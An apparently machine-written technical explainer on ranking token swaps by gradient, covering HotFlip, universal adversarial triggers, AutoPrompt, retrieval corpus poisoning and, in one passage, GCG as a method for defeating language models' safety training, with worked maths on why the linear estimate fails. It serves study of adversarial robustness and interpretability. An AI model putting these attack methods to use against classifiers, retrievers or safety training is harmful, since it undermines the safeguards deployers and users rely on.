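# Ranking token swaps by gradient: why the estimate is approximate and how often it fails

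## Tokens, embeddings and the cost of testing every swap

Ranking token swaps by gradient estimates which single replacement in a text would change a language model's output most, without trying every replacement. Researchers use it to find inputs that a text classifier gets wrong, to build passages that a search system ranks too highly, and to study what activates a particular unit inside a model. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) proposed the method in *HotFlip* for classifiers that process text character by character, and others have since adapted it to models that work on words and parts of words. The estimates are approximate, and the replacement with the best estimate is often not the best replacement.

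### From text to vectors

A token is a word or part of a word (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Language modelling starts by turning text into tokens. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it accepts, which its designers fix before training. One common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, described in the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a collection of documents, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare words as several. BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, uses a related scheme called WordPiece. It splits "lossless" into "loss" and "##less", where the hash marks show that the piece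 continues a word (*Pretraining without Wordpieces*, 2022).

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, the default value in Hugging Face's documentation for the model. Many of the classifiers and search encoders in this literature descend from BERT, so this is a reasonable figure for estimating the computation needed to test every swap. Newer models can have much larger vocabularies. *Embeddings*, on the teaching site mlx.void.app, gives roughly 248,320 tokens for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba.

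Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table of numbers called the embedding matrix. This row is the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up before any other computation. In BERT, the matrix has 30,522 rows and 768 columns, or about 23.4 million numbers.

The lookup can also be described as a matrix multiplication. A one-hot vector represents the token. It is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix leaves only the token's row, which is its embedding. artint.info's *Neural Models for Sequences* describes the operation as selecting one weight for each unit in the next layer. Software usually fetches the row directly, which gives the same result.

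Before passing a token's embedding to its later layers, BERT adds a vector for the token's position in the text and another for the sentence it belongs to, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Neither added vector depends on which token occupies the position. A token swap, which replaces the token at one position with another from the vocabulary, therefore changes the sum by exactly the difference between two rows of the embedding matrix.

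The summed vectors then go through a stack of layers called transformer blocks. The base version of BERT has 12, and Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft gives a range of 12 to 96 or more for transformers generally. Every block contains an attention step, which updates the vector at each position with a weighted sum of information from other positions, and a feedforward network, which transforms each vector separately. Because of the attention steps, a swap at one position can alter the vectors at many others, and the effect of a new token depends on the text around it. Depending on the task, a final layer turns the result into probabilities for a set of classes, a single vector that stands for a whole passage, or probabilities for the next token.

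### What the attacker wants to change

A loss is a single number that measures how far a model's output is from a stated goal. A forward pass runs the model on an input and calculates the loss. A backward pass goes through the same calculations in reverse and produces a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if a number in the calculation changed very slightly. Developers train models using the gradient with respect to the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input's embeddings.

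Whoever runs such a search is usually called the "attacker", even when the purpose is to understand the model. The attacker tries to choose tokens that lower or raise a specified loss, which depends on the application.

For a text classifier, the loss is usually the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. It is close to 0 when the classifier is confident and right, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which raise this loss to produce any mistake, from targeted attacks, which lower the log-loss of a chosen wrong class.

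Search systems lead to a different loss. A dense retriever compares texts as vectors: one encoder turns a query $q$ into a vector $E_q(q)$, another turns a passage $a$ into a vector $E_p(a)$, and the inner product of the two is their similarity. The system returns the passages with the highest similarity to the query. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, searched for passages with a high average similarity to a whole set of queries, in order to test whether retrievers would return them for queries that had played no part in the search. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, write the same aim as a loss to lower:

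$$\ell(a) = -\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q)^\top E_p(a)$$

where $Q$ is the set of queries. An average of inner products equals the inner product with the average query vector. Once the attacker has encoded the queries, then, each new version of the passage costs one forward pass, however many queries there are.

In interpretability research, the quantity of interest lies inside the model. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched for short texts that activate a chosen neuron or other internal feature as strongly as possible, so the loss is minus the activation. One neuron in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B, an openly available language model, responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and also to the misspelling "exmaple". Because searching for activation alone tends to produce gibberish, they added a penalty, with an adjustable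 weight, for text to which a language model assigns low probability. They also note that the method requires any such objective to be differentiable with respect to the one-hot vectors of the input, since otherwise there is no gradient to compute.

Computing that gradient requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's parameters and can run a backward pass through them. An attacker with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and observe outputs, can still test a swap exactly if the loss can be read from those outputs, but can't use the gradient to rank swaps. The attacker also can't easily get around this by using a similar model's parameters. When Zhong and colleagues tried passages built for one encoder on a closely related one, fewer than 0.5% of the attacks succeeded, and none did across different families of encoder.

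### The exact loss change and what it costs

Some notation makes the problem precise.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $i$ | a position in the text |
| $u$ | the token currently at position $i$ |
| $v$ | a candidate to replace it |
| $e_u$, $e_v$ | the embeddings of $u$ and $v$ |
| $L$ | the loss |
| $g_i$ | the gradient of $L$ with respect to the embedding at position $i$, taken at the current text |

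In BERT, $g_i$ is a list of 768 numbers, one for each coordinate of the embedding. One backward pass computes $g_i$ for every position in the text.

The exact loss change of a swap is the loss after the swap minus the loss before it:

$$\Delta L(i, v) = L(\text{text with } v \text{ at position } i) - L(\text{current text})$$

The loss change is exact because it comes from running the model on the swapped text. Ebrahimi and colleagues give an example from a classifier that sorted news items into four topics and used single characters as tokens. For an item about the centenary of the South African township of Soweto, it assigned a probability of 57% to the correct topic, World. After they changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P, it assigned 95% to Science/Technology, which left at most 5% for World. The log-loss rose from about 0.56 to at least 3.0, so the exact loss change from this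 swap was at least 2.4.

Finding the best swap this way means computing $\Delta L$ for every possible swap. In a 30-token passage, the length Su and colleagues used in their experiments, BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows 30,521 replacements at each position, or 915,630 swaps in total. Each swap needs its own forward pass, and the unaltered text needs one more, so a full round takes about 916,000 forward passes. That round gives the attacker only the best single swap for that text.

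Attacks usually make more than one swap. Su and colleagues ran their searches for 2,000 steps. If each step tested every swap exactly, one passage would take about 1.8 billion forward passes. At an assumed speed of 1,000 passes a second, each step would last 15 minutes and the whole search three weeks. With a vocabulary the size of Qwen3.5-0.8B's, each step would take about eight times as long, not counting the extra time the larger model would need for each pass.

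There are too many combinations of swaps to test. A passage of 30 tokens has about 400 billion possible pairs of swaps at different positions. Su and colleagues estimate that there are about $10^{135}$ complete passages of that length, using a slightly larger vocabulary of 32,500. Searches therefore make one swap at a time, or develop a few promising candidates in parallel, and may miss the best passage overall. The work of finding a good single swap has to be repeated at every step.

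Using the gradient avoids nearly all of this work. Ebrahimi and colleagues need one forward pass and one backward pass to estimate the effect of every swap at every position, while *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the alternative as a forward pass for each possible swap. A backward pass takes about as much compute as one or two forward passes. Combining $g_i$ with the embedding matrix then gives each swap a first-order score, which is the loss change that the gradient predicts. Zhong and colleagues point out that this step only requires multiplying the matrix by the gradient vector.

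The gradient method also requires less computation when searching for several changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising altered texts at each step and makes one more change to each. For up to $r$ changes, the gradient method needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Exact testing multiplies the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary. With a beam of 10 and five changes to the 30-token passage, the gradient method needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while exact testing needs up to 46 million forward passes.

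These counts assume that any token may replace any other. Many attacks on classifiers restrict the swaps, because changing a sentence's meaning may also change its correct label. For instance, Roth and colleagues describe attacks that take replacements only from a list of synonyms. With 20 permitted synonyms at each of 30 positions, a full round takes 600 forward passes. That is practical on most models, so an attacker may have little reason to estimate the effects of swaps instead of testing them. The gradient is most useful when any token in the vocabulary is allowed, as in the retrieval and interpretability searches.

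### Why images are different

The search for a damaging change is simpler with an image model, which also has a loss and a gradient with respect to its input. A typical image file stores each pixel's brightness in 256 levels, so the smallest change is less than half a percent of the full range, and the model treats the values as continuous. An attacker can move all the pixels a little in the direction the gradient gives, compute a new gradient, and repeat. Every intermediate result is still an image, or very nearly one. Interpretability researchers have long adjusted pictures this way to find out what activates a unit in a vision model, and Thompson and colleagues attribute the slower progress with text to text being discrete.

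No other token lies a small step away from "good" in the embedding space. An attacker can calculate a point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and "terrific", and the model will produce an output for it, but no text corresponds to that point. Su and colleagues warn that gradient descent on the embeddings may end in a solution that exists only in the embedding space, far from any valid text. Replacing such a solution with the nearest real token does not reliably fix the problem. Thompson and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which an optimised embedding could lose its high activation when researchers replaced it with the closest token.

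Replacing token $u$ with token $v$ at position $i$ moves the embedding there by $e_v - e_u$, and the attacker can't take only part of that step. The gradient $g_i$ gives the slope of the loss only at the start of the step.

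## How a gradient is made to rank token swaps

The method first relaxes the input, letting it take values between tokens so that the loss has a gradient with respect to it. It then linearises the loss, using that gradient to predict the loss after a swap. Relaxation adds no error at real tokens, so any mistake in the ranking comes from linearisation.

### Relaxation

The lookup multiplies the one-hot vector $x$ for the token at position $i$ by the embedding matrix $E$:

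$$z = E^\top x$$

where $z$ is the vector that enters the model at that position.

The multiplication also works when $x$ is not one-hot, and the relaxation allows $x$ to be any list of real numbers, even if some are negative or they add up to more than 1. If $x$ has 0.5 at "good", 0.5 at "terrific" and 0 elsewhere, $z$ lies halfway between the two embeddings. The relaxed loss $\tilde L(z)$ is the loss that the model computes with $z$ at position $i$ and the rest of the text unchanged. It is defined at every point of the embedding space, and its gradient at $e_u$ is $g_i$.

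At a real token, the relaxed loss equals the true loss. A one-hot vector for $v$ produces $e_v$, which is the vector the model would have looked up anyway. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) includes the same observation about mixtures of tokens: when the mixture puts all its weight on one token, its embedding is that token's embedding. The exact loss change is therefore

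$$\Delta L(i, v) = \tilde L(e_v) - \tilde L(e_u)$$

with no approximation. The relaxation doesn't save any work by itself, however, because computing $\tilde L(e_v)$ takes the same forward pass as testing the swap.

The argument depends on each token having one fixed embedding. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, also attacked classifiers built on ELMo, an older model that gives a word a different vector in each context. Because ELMo has no fixed table of word vectors, they swapped single characters, whose embeddings don't depend on context.

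Models that use parts of words as tokens raise another difficulty. After a swap, two neighbouring tokens may spell something that the tokenizer would divide differently, so if the attacker submits the result as text, the model receives different tokens from the ones the attacker chose. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by turning the tokens back into text after each replacement and tokenizing it again. They found that the problem rarely affected their searches, which changed only about three to six tokens.

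### Linearisation

A swap moves the embedding at position $i$ in a straight line from $e_u$ to $e_v$. Let $t$ measure the progress along this line, from 0 at the current token to 1 at the new one, and consider the loss on the way:

$$\phi(t) = \tilde L\big(e_u + t\,(e_v - e_u)\big)$$

Then $\phi(0)$ is the current loss and $\phi(1)$ is the loss after the swap. By the chain rule, the slope at the start of the line is

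$$\phi'(0) = (e_v - e_u)^\top g_i$$

Linearisation assumes that the loss keeps this slope all the way to $e_v$. As $t$ increases by exactly 1, the predicted change equals the slope:

$$\Delta L(i, v) \approx s(i, v) = (e_v - e_u)^\top g_i$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, and $s(i, v)$ is the first-order score of the swap. The linearisation error is the exact loss change minus this score. It equals the average slope of the loss along the line between the two tokens' embeddings, minus the slope at the start, so it is zero if the loss is linear along that line.

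Scoring a swap in BERT means multiplying each of the 768 coordinates of $e_v - e_u$ by the matching coordinate of $g_i$ and adding the products. An attacker looks for the most negative score to lower the loss, or the most positive to raise it. Roth and colleagues prefer the dot product to cosine similarity because the length of the movement matters as well as its direction, and cosine similarity compares only directions.

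Multiplying $E$ by $g_i$ to score the whole vocabulary takes about 23.4 million multiplications per position in BERT. Wallace and colleagues report that this took less computation than a forward pass in every model they considered. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for finding prompts that reveal what a language model has learned. It compares the computation needed for scoring to that of the model's last layer, which also multiplies a vector by a matrix with one row per token.

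### An example with four candidates

Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates and that the current token sits at $(0, 0)$. The relaxed loss at its position is

$$L(x, y) = 6 - 2x - y + x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$$

where $x$ and $y$ are now the two coordinates of the embedding. The current loss is 6, and the attacker wants to lower it. The vocabulary offers four replacements: $a$ at $(3, 0)$, $b$ at $(1, 1)$, $c$ at $(0, 1)$ and $d$ at $(0, -4)$.

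Differentiating gives a slope of $-2 + 2x$ in the first coordinate and $-1 - y$ in the second, so the gradient at $(0, 0)$ is $(-2, -1)$. The current token is at the origin, so the difference between the embeddings is the candidate's embedding.

| Candidate | Embedding | First-order score | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $(3, 0)$ | $3 \times (-2) + 0 \times (-1) = -6$ | 0 |
| $b$ | $(1, 1)$ | $1 \times (-2) + 1 \times (-1) = -3$ | 3 |
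| $c$ | $(0, 1)$ | $0 \times (-2) + 1 \times (-1) = -1$ | 5 |
| $d$ | $(0, -4)$ | $0 \times (-2) + (-4) \times (-1) = +4$ | 10 |

The predicted ranking, from best to worst, is $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$, with $d$ predicted to raise the loss by 4. Cosine similarity would put $b$ ahead of $a$, because $b$ lies closer to the direction of steepest descent. The dot product puts $a$ first because $a$ is about twice as far from the current token as $b$, and a constant slope produces a larger drop over a longer distance. The terms $x^2$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}y^2$ do not affect any of these scores, since their slopes are zero at the origin, but they do affect the exact loss changes.

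### One-hot gradients and embedding gradients

Papers differ in which gradient they compute. Ebrahimi and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the one-hot vector, while Wallace and colleagues and Shin and colleagues differentiate it with respect to the embedding. The choice makes no difference to the ranking. Because $z = E^\top x$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \tilde L}{\partial x} = E\,g_i \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{\partial \tilde L}{\partial x_v} = e_v^\top g_i$$

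The one-hot gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, and the entry for $v$ is the dot product of $e_v$ with the embedding gradient. In the example, the entries for $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are $-6$, $-3$, $-1$ and $+4$, and the entry for the current token is 0.

Ebrahimi and colleagues represent a swap as a vector with $-1$ at the old token, $+1$ at the new one and 0 everywhere else. Its dot product with the one-hot gradient is the entry for $v$ minus the entry for $u$:

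$$\frac{\partial \tilde L}{\partial x_v} - \frac{\partial \tilde L}{\partial x_u} = e_v^\top g_i - e_u^\top g_i = s(i, v)$$

Both routes lead to the same number, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

Even so, some descriptions treat the two gradients as competing methods. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which searches for tokens that make language models behave erratically, presents AutoPrompt as an improvement on HotFlip. The paper says that AutoPrompt uses embedding gradients "instead of relying on gradients from one-hot encodings" and evaluates several candidates in each round. Since both gradients give identical scores, only the extra evaluations can explain a better choice of swap.

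The embedding gradient and the one-hot gradient give different results when an attacker takes small steps instead of swapping tokens. A step of size $\alpha$ against the embedding gradient moves $z$ by $-\alpha g_i$. The same step against the one-hot gradient moves $x$ by $-\alpha E g_i$, which moves $z$ by $-\alpha E^\top E g_i$, usually in a different direction. This affects methods that adjust a continuous input over many steps, but not the ranking of swaps.

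### Comparing swaps at different positions

The score has two parts, $e_v^\top g_i$ and $e_u^\top g_i$. Once the attacker has chosen which position to change, $e_u^\top g_i$ is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect their ranking. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, therefore omit it and rank the candidates at each position by $e_v^\top g_i$ alone.

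Between positions, the part with the current token can change the order, because both the token and the gradient are different. Take two positions in an invented text, where the attacker again wants to lower the loss:

| Position | $e_u^\top g_i$ for the current token | $e_v^\top g_i$ for the best candidate | First-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-5$ | $-6$ | $-1$ |
| 2 | $+2$ | $-2$ | $-4$ |

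The swap at position 2 should lower the loss by 4, and the swap at position 1 should lower it by only 1. Ranking by $e_v^\top g_i$ alone puts position 1 first, because the swap there scores $-6$, compared with $-2$ at position 2. That ranking leaves out the score of the token being replaced, which is $-5$ at position 1.

The attacker also can't tell from the sign of the shortened form whether a candidate should improve on the current token, because a swap with a negative $e_v^\top g_i$ may have a positive score. The two forms agree in the four-candidate example only because the current token is at the origin.

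Whether leaving out the term does harm depends on how the search compares candidates. Shin and colleagues rank candidates for one position at a time, so they lose nothing by omitting it. Wallace, Stern and Song consider every position, but they take the best 50 candidates from each and compare those by their actual losses. Ebrahimi and colleagues choose the position and the character together from the estimates alone, and they keep both parts of the score.

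### From HotFlip to current methods

HotFlip relies on the estimates throughout its beam search. It compares sequences of changes by adding up the first-order scores of the individual changes, taking a new gradient after each one. It doesn't first calculate the exact loss for a group of promising swaps.

They also extend the score to insertions and deletions. Inserting a character into a word pushes the following characters one place to the right, which amounts to a series of swaps, so they add up the scores of those swaps. A longer series would get a larger total merely because it involves more swaps. They correct for this by dividing the total by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the vector containing the $-1$s and $+1$s for all $N$ swaps.

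Ebrahimi and colleagues needed a quicker version for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered texts to make it harder to fool. They took the best-scoring swaps from a single backward pass and applied them all at once, changing 20% of the characters. This also assumes that each swap's effect doesn't depend on the others. Roth and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds in most cases, or that the loss is close to linear, but note that searches usually succeed anyway.

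Wallace and colleagues changed the task from altering one text to finding a trigger, a short sequence of tokens that causes errors when added to any text. They started with a neutral trigger such as "the the the", added it to a batch of examples, and averaged the gradients over the batch. Because a swap's score is a dot product with the gradient, the averaged gradient gives each swap's average score, so one ranking applies to the whole batch. They shortlisted the top-ranked swaps and chose among them by computing the exact loss on the batch. For a sentiment classifier, with 20 candidates at each position, the search ended with "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to positive film reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

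Shin and colleagues used the same approach to find useful prompts. They combine a film review with a few trigger tokens and a blank, and ask a language model to fill the blank. Words such as "marvelous" count as a positive verdict. They rank token swaps by the estimated increase in the probability of the correct verdict, largest first. In each round, they score the vocabulary on one batch of training examples and choose among the best candidates on a separate batch, so the winner is less likely to suit only the examples that produced the gradient. With the resulting prompt, RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly without further training, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. The best template for RoBERTa added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review.

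Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for defeating the safety training of language models, also combines one-hot gradients with exact tests of many candidate swaps, as Wu and colleagues describe.

The formula remains in use in 2026, and not only for attacks. *ADAPT* (2026) is about finding texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model, and it calls the score the "GCG estimate". In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rank replacement tokens by their effect on the vectors that a search encoder produces for a set of documents. They pick the position at random before ranking the candidates, so they can use the shortened form $e_v^\top g_i$.

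Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, study how a developer could stop others from training a model on the reasoning that the developer's model writes out. One of their methods alters this reasoning so that a model trained on it performs worse. Like Ebrahimi and colleagues, they select each swap by its estimate. They use the full score to choose the best combination of position and token, make the swap, and repeat until they have changed 30 tokens.

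The score can also measure how much an existing token contributes. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) deals with reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. The question is how much of the grade each token is responsible for. Replacing every token in turn with an empty "null" token would take one forward pass per token. The approximation needs a single backward pass:

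$$I_i \approx (e_i - e_\varnothing)^\top \nabla_{e_i} R$$

where $R$ is the reward, $e_i$ the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $e_\varnothing$ that of the null token. This is the first-order score for swapping in the null token, with the sign reversed so that a helpful token gets a positive value. There is only one candidate at each position and the comparison is between positions, so the term for the current token has to stay.

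### Methods that optimise first and round afterwards

Some methods use gradients to adjust a continuous input over many small steps and later convert it to real tokens, rather than ranking swaps.

Wallace and colleagues tried a simple version as an alternative to their ranking. They took a small step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient, from $e_u$ to $e_u - \alpha g_i$, and replaced the current token with the one whose embedding was nearest to the new point. Expanding the squared distance shows how this relates to the first-order score:

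$$\|e_v - (e_u - \alpha g_i)\|^2 = \|e_v - e_u\|^2 + 2\alpha\, s(i, v) + \alpha^2 \|g_i\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every candidate. Dividing the rest by $2\alpha$ leaves the first-order score plus a penalty of $\|e_v - e_u\|^2 / 2\alpha$ for distance. With a small step, the penalty can be large enough that the nearest token is the current one, so nothing changes. In the example with four candidates, a step of 0.1 leads to $(0.2, 0.1)$, and the nearest token is the current one at the origin. A step of 1 leads to $(2, 1)$, and the nearest token is $b$, although $a$ has the better score. Wallace and colleagues found that ranking by the score converged faster and used it in all their experiments.

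Other methods take many steps before they round. The approach in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* gives every token in the vocabulary an adjustable number at each position and turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of all the embeddings. To calculate the weights, it uses the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\pi_j = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_j + \gamma_j)/T\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\theta_k + \gamma_k)/T\big)}$$

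Here $\theta_j$ is the adjustable number for token $j$, $\gamma_j$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is a temperature. The noise makes each calculation resemble a random draw from the vocabulary, and the temperature controls how close the weights come to a one-hot vector. Suppose there are only two tokens, and $\theta_j + \gamma_j$ is 2 for one and 1 for the other. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the model receives a mixture of both. At 0.1, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, which is nearly a single token. The weights change smoothly with $\theta$, so gradient descent can adjust all the positions together.

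Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* that a weighted mixture of tokens may fool the classifier even when the token with the largest weight does not. They try to reduce this mismatch by optimising the sum of two losses, one for the mixture and one for the text with the highest-weighted tokens.

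The method in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) keeps a continuous version of the prompt and rounds each of its vectors to the nearest real token embedding before each forward pass. It calculates the gradient at these real embeddings but applies the update to the continuous version. Small updates can therefore accumulate until a different token becomes the nearest, even if no single update is large enough to change the token.

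Ma and colleagues tested a continuous method of this kind alongside their token swaps. They moved all the embeddings in a piece of reasoning for 10 steps, kept every coordinate within 0.25 of its original value, and then chose the nearest token at each position. On a set of school mathematics problems, this changed more than 100 tokens per piece on average, compared with 30 with swapping. Making more swaps would have taken more computing time, whereas the continuous method updates every position at each step.

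Methods that round to real tokens only at the end can lose their gains when they round. A search that ranks swaps avoids this because its text always consists of real tokens. Ranking by gradient can still put the wrong swap first, but one forward pass on the new text is enough to check the swap.

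## Why the linear estimate can mislead

The slope of the loss usually changes between the current token and the new one, so the first-order score can be too high or too low. The ranking is wrong when these errors reverse the order of two swaps.

### The size of the error

Let $\delta = e_v - e_u$ be the difference between the two embeddings. If the relaxed loss has second derivatives along the line between them, Taylor's theorem gives the linearisation error exactly:

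$$\Delta L(i, v) - s(i, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the relaxed loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, evaluated at some point between $e_u$ and $e_v$. The theorem guarantees that such a point exists but doesn't locate it.

$\delta^\top H \delta$ measures how the loss curves in the direction of the swap. If it is positive, the exact loss change is higher than the score, so an attacker trying to lower the loss gets a smaller reduction than the score predicts, or a larger one if it is negative. Some networks contain functions with sharp corners, where second derivatives don't exist. The Hessian formula doesn't apply in that case, but the error is still the average slope along the line minus the slope at the start.

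A bound on the error doesn't require the Hessian. Suppose the gradients at any two points on the line differ by at most $M$ times the distance between those points. After a fraction $t$ of the journey, the slope along the line has changed by at most $tM\|\delta\|^2$. Averaging this from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ gives

$$|\Delta L(i, v) - s(i, v)| \le \frac{M}{2}\|\delta\|^2$$

In a given direction, doubling the distance doubles the score but quadruples the bound.

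*Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) uses the same bound to analyse a method for sampling from probability distributions over discrete data, such as black-and-white images or protein sequences. The sampler uses one gradient to estimate how each possible change to a single variable would affect the log-probability. It proposes changes with higher estimates more often, then calculates the exact log-probability to decide whether to accept the proposal.

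Measuring distance between one-hot vectors instead of embeddings gives the same bound for every swap, because any two one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, however similar the two tokens' embeddings are. Using embeddings is more informative here because it gives nearby tokens a smaller bound.

They also prove that their sampler converges at least $e^{-MD^2/2}$ times as fast as one that uses exact changes, where $D$ is the largest distance a permitted move covers. Their example is an Ising model, a grid of on-off variables, each linked to its neighbours. With a link strength of 0.1, $M$ is at most 0.8 and $D$ is 1, so the factor is 0.67. If $M$ were 10, the factor would be 0.007.

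Such bounds can be very pessimistic. In the Ising model, no variable is linked to itself, so the log-probability is linear in each variable separately. The gradient therefore exactly predicts the effect of changing one variable, but the bound still allows an error of up to 0.4.

### The four candidates again

In the earlier example with four candidates, the current token was at the origin and the relaxed loss was $6 - 2x - y + x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$. Its Hessian is the same everywhere:

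$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a candidate at $(x, y)$, the linearisation error is therefore $x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$. Adding it to the first-order score gives the exact loss change.

| Candidate | Embedding | First-order score | Linearisation error | Exact loss change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $(3, 0)$ | $-6$ | $+9$ | $+3$ |
| $b$ | $(1, 1)$ | $-3$ | $+0.5$ | $-2.5$ |
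| $c$ | $(0, 1)$ | $-1$ | $-0.5$ | $-1.5$ |
| $d$ | $(0, -4)$ | $+4$ | $-8$ | $-4$ |

The attacker wants to lower the loss. Candidate $a$ has the best score but raises the loss by 3. Candidate $d$ has the worst score but is the best choice because it lowers the loss by 4. The exact ranking is $d$, $b$, $c$, $a$.

Moving towards $a$ first lowers the loss from 6 to 5 at $x = 1$, but the loss is back at 6 by $x = 2$ and reaches 9 at $x = 3$, where $a$ is. Moving towards $d$ first raises the loss to 6.5 at $y = -1$, but the loss returns to 6 at $y = -2$ and drops to 2 at $y = -4$. In both cases the gradient gives the correct sign for the initial change in loss but the wrong sign for the total change. The estimates for $b$ and $c$ have small errors because these candidates are close to the current token.

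### When the ranking is certain

Write $B_v = \tfrac{M}{2}\|e_v - e_u\|^2$ for the bound on a swap to $v$. Suppose that $v$ has a lower score than another candidate $w$. The exact loss change for $v$ is at most $s_v + B_v$, and the exact loss change for $w$ is at least $s_w - B_w$. The swap to $v$ is therefore certain to be better if

$$s_w - s_v > B_v + B_w$$

The gap between the scores has to exceed the sum of the two bounds. The same test works for swaps at different positions, as long as each bound uses an $M$ that is valid for its position.

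In the four-candidate example, $M$ is 2, so each bound equals the squared distance, which is 9 for $a$, 2 for $b$, 1 for $c$ and 16 for $d$. None of the six pairs passes the test. The closest is $b$ and $c$, whose scores differ by 2 while their bounds add up to 3. The gradient can still correctly rank a pair that fails the test, as it does with $b$ and $c$.

If all four candidates were ten times closer to the current token, the scores would be a tenth as large and the bounds a hundredth as large. Every pair would then pass, and the gradient would rank the candidates correctly as $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$. Candidate $a$ would lower the loss by 0.51, close to the predicted 0.6.

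An attacker would have to apply the test against 30,520 other candidates to be certain that the top-ranked swap at one position in BERT is the best. A valid $M$ for a transformer is also hard to calculate, and may be so large that few pairs pass. The scores are still informative without a guarantee. Su and colleagues found that the best token was among the ten highest-ranked 58% of the time.

### Evidence from attribution patching

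In a smooth model, all linearisation error is due to curvature. Some of the most detailed evidence about the sources of that curvature comes from interpretability research on the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on one text, replace the value of one internal component with its value on a second text, and measure how the output changes. Each component needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates all these changes at once by multiplying the difference between each component's two values by the output's gradient with respect to that component. This is the first-order score with an internal vector in place of the embedding. If the component is the embedding at one position, and the texts differ only in the token there, activation patching is the same as a token swap.

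Nanda's *Attribution Patching* compared the estimates with exact results on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. It used the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and a version in which Mary gives the bag, which changes the expected next word from "Mary" to "John". The estimates were good for individual attention heads and for most layers' outputs, but bad for the first feedforward layer and for the residual stream, the running total at each position to which every layer adds its output. The residual stream starts as the input embedding, so the estimates were bad for the kind of component that a token swap changes. However, these results come from one task on one small model.

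Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, made a more systematic comparison on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They focused on false negatives, which are components with a large exact effect but a small estimate. They didn't assess how common false positives were, because an exact test of the top-ranked components would reveal them. A false negative can stay hidden unless someone tests components far down the list.

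Overall, attribution patching found the most important components with much less computation than the other methods the researchers tried. But they mostly tested it on single neurons and parts of attention heads, which they expect a linear estimate to suit better than whole layers. The method's success is therefore weaker evidence about token swaps than their explanations of its failures.

### Long distances

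If two token embeddings have the same length $r$ and a cosine similarity of $c$, the distance between them is $r\sqrt{2 - 2c}$. When $c$ is below 0.5, this distance is greater than $r$, so swapping one token for the other moves the input further than replacing the embedding with zeros would.

The bound on the error grows with the square of the distance, but it is only a conjecture that distance is the main reason for wrong rankings in real models. Wu and colleagues attribute the inaccurate estimates in AutoPrompt and GCG to distant tokens, and their own search considers only tokens near the current one. Nanda's results are consistent with the conjecture, because the residual stream undergoes larger changes than a single head's output. But the residual stream also differs from a head in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

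### Points between tokens

During training, a language model receives only the embeddings of real tokens. Its parameters also determine how it responds to points between those embeddings, but training doesn't directly require the loss to change steadily from one token to another.

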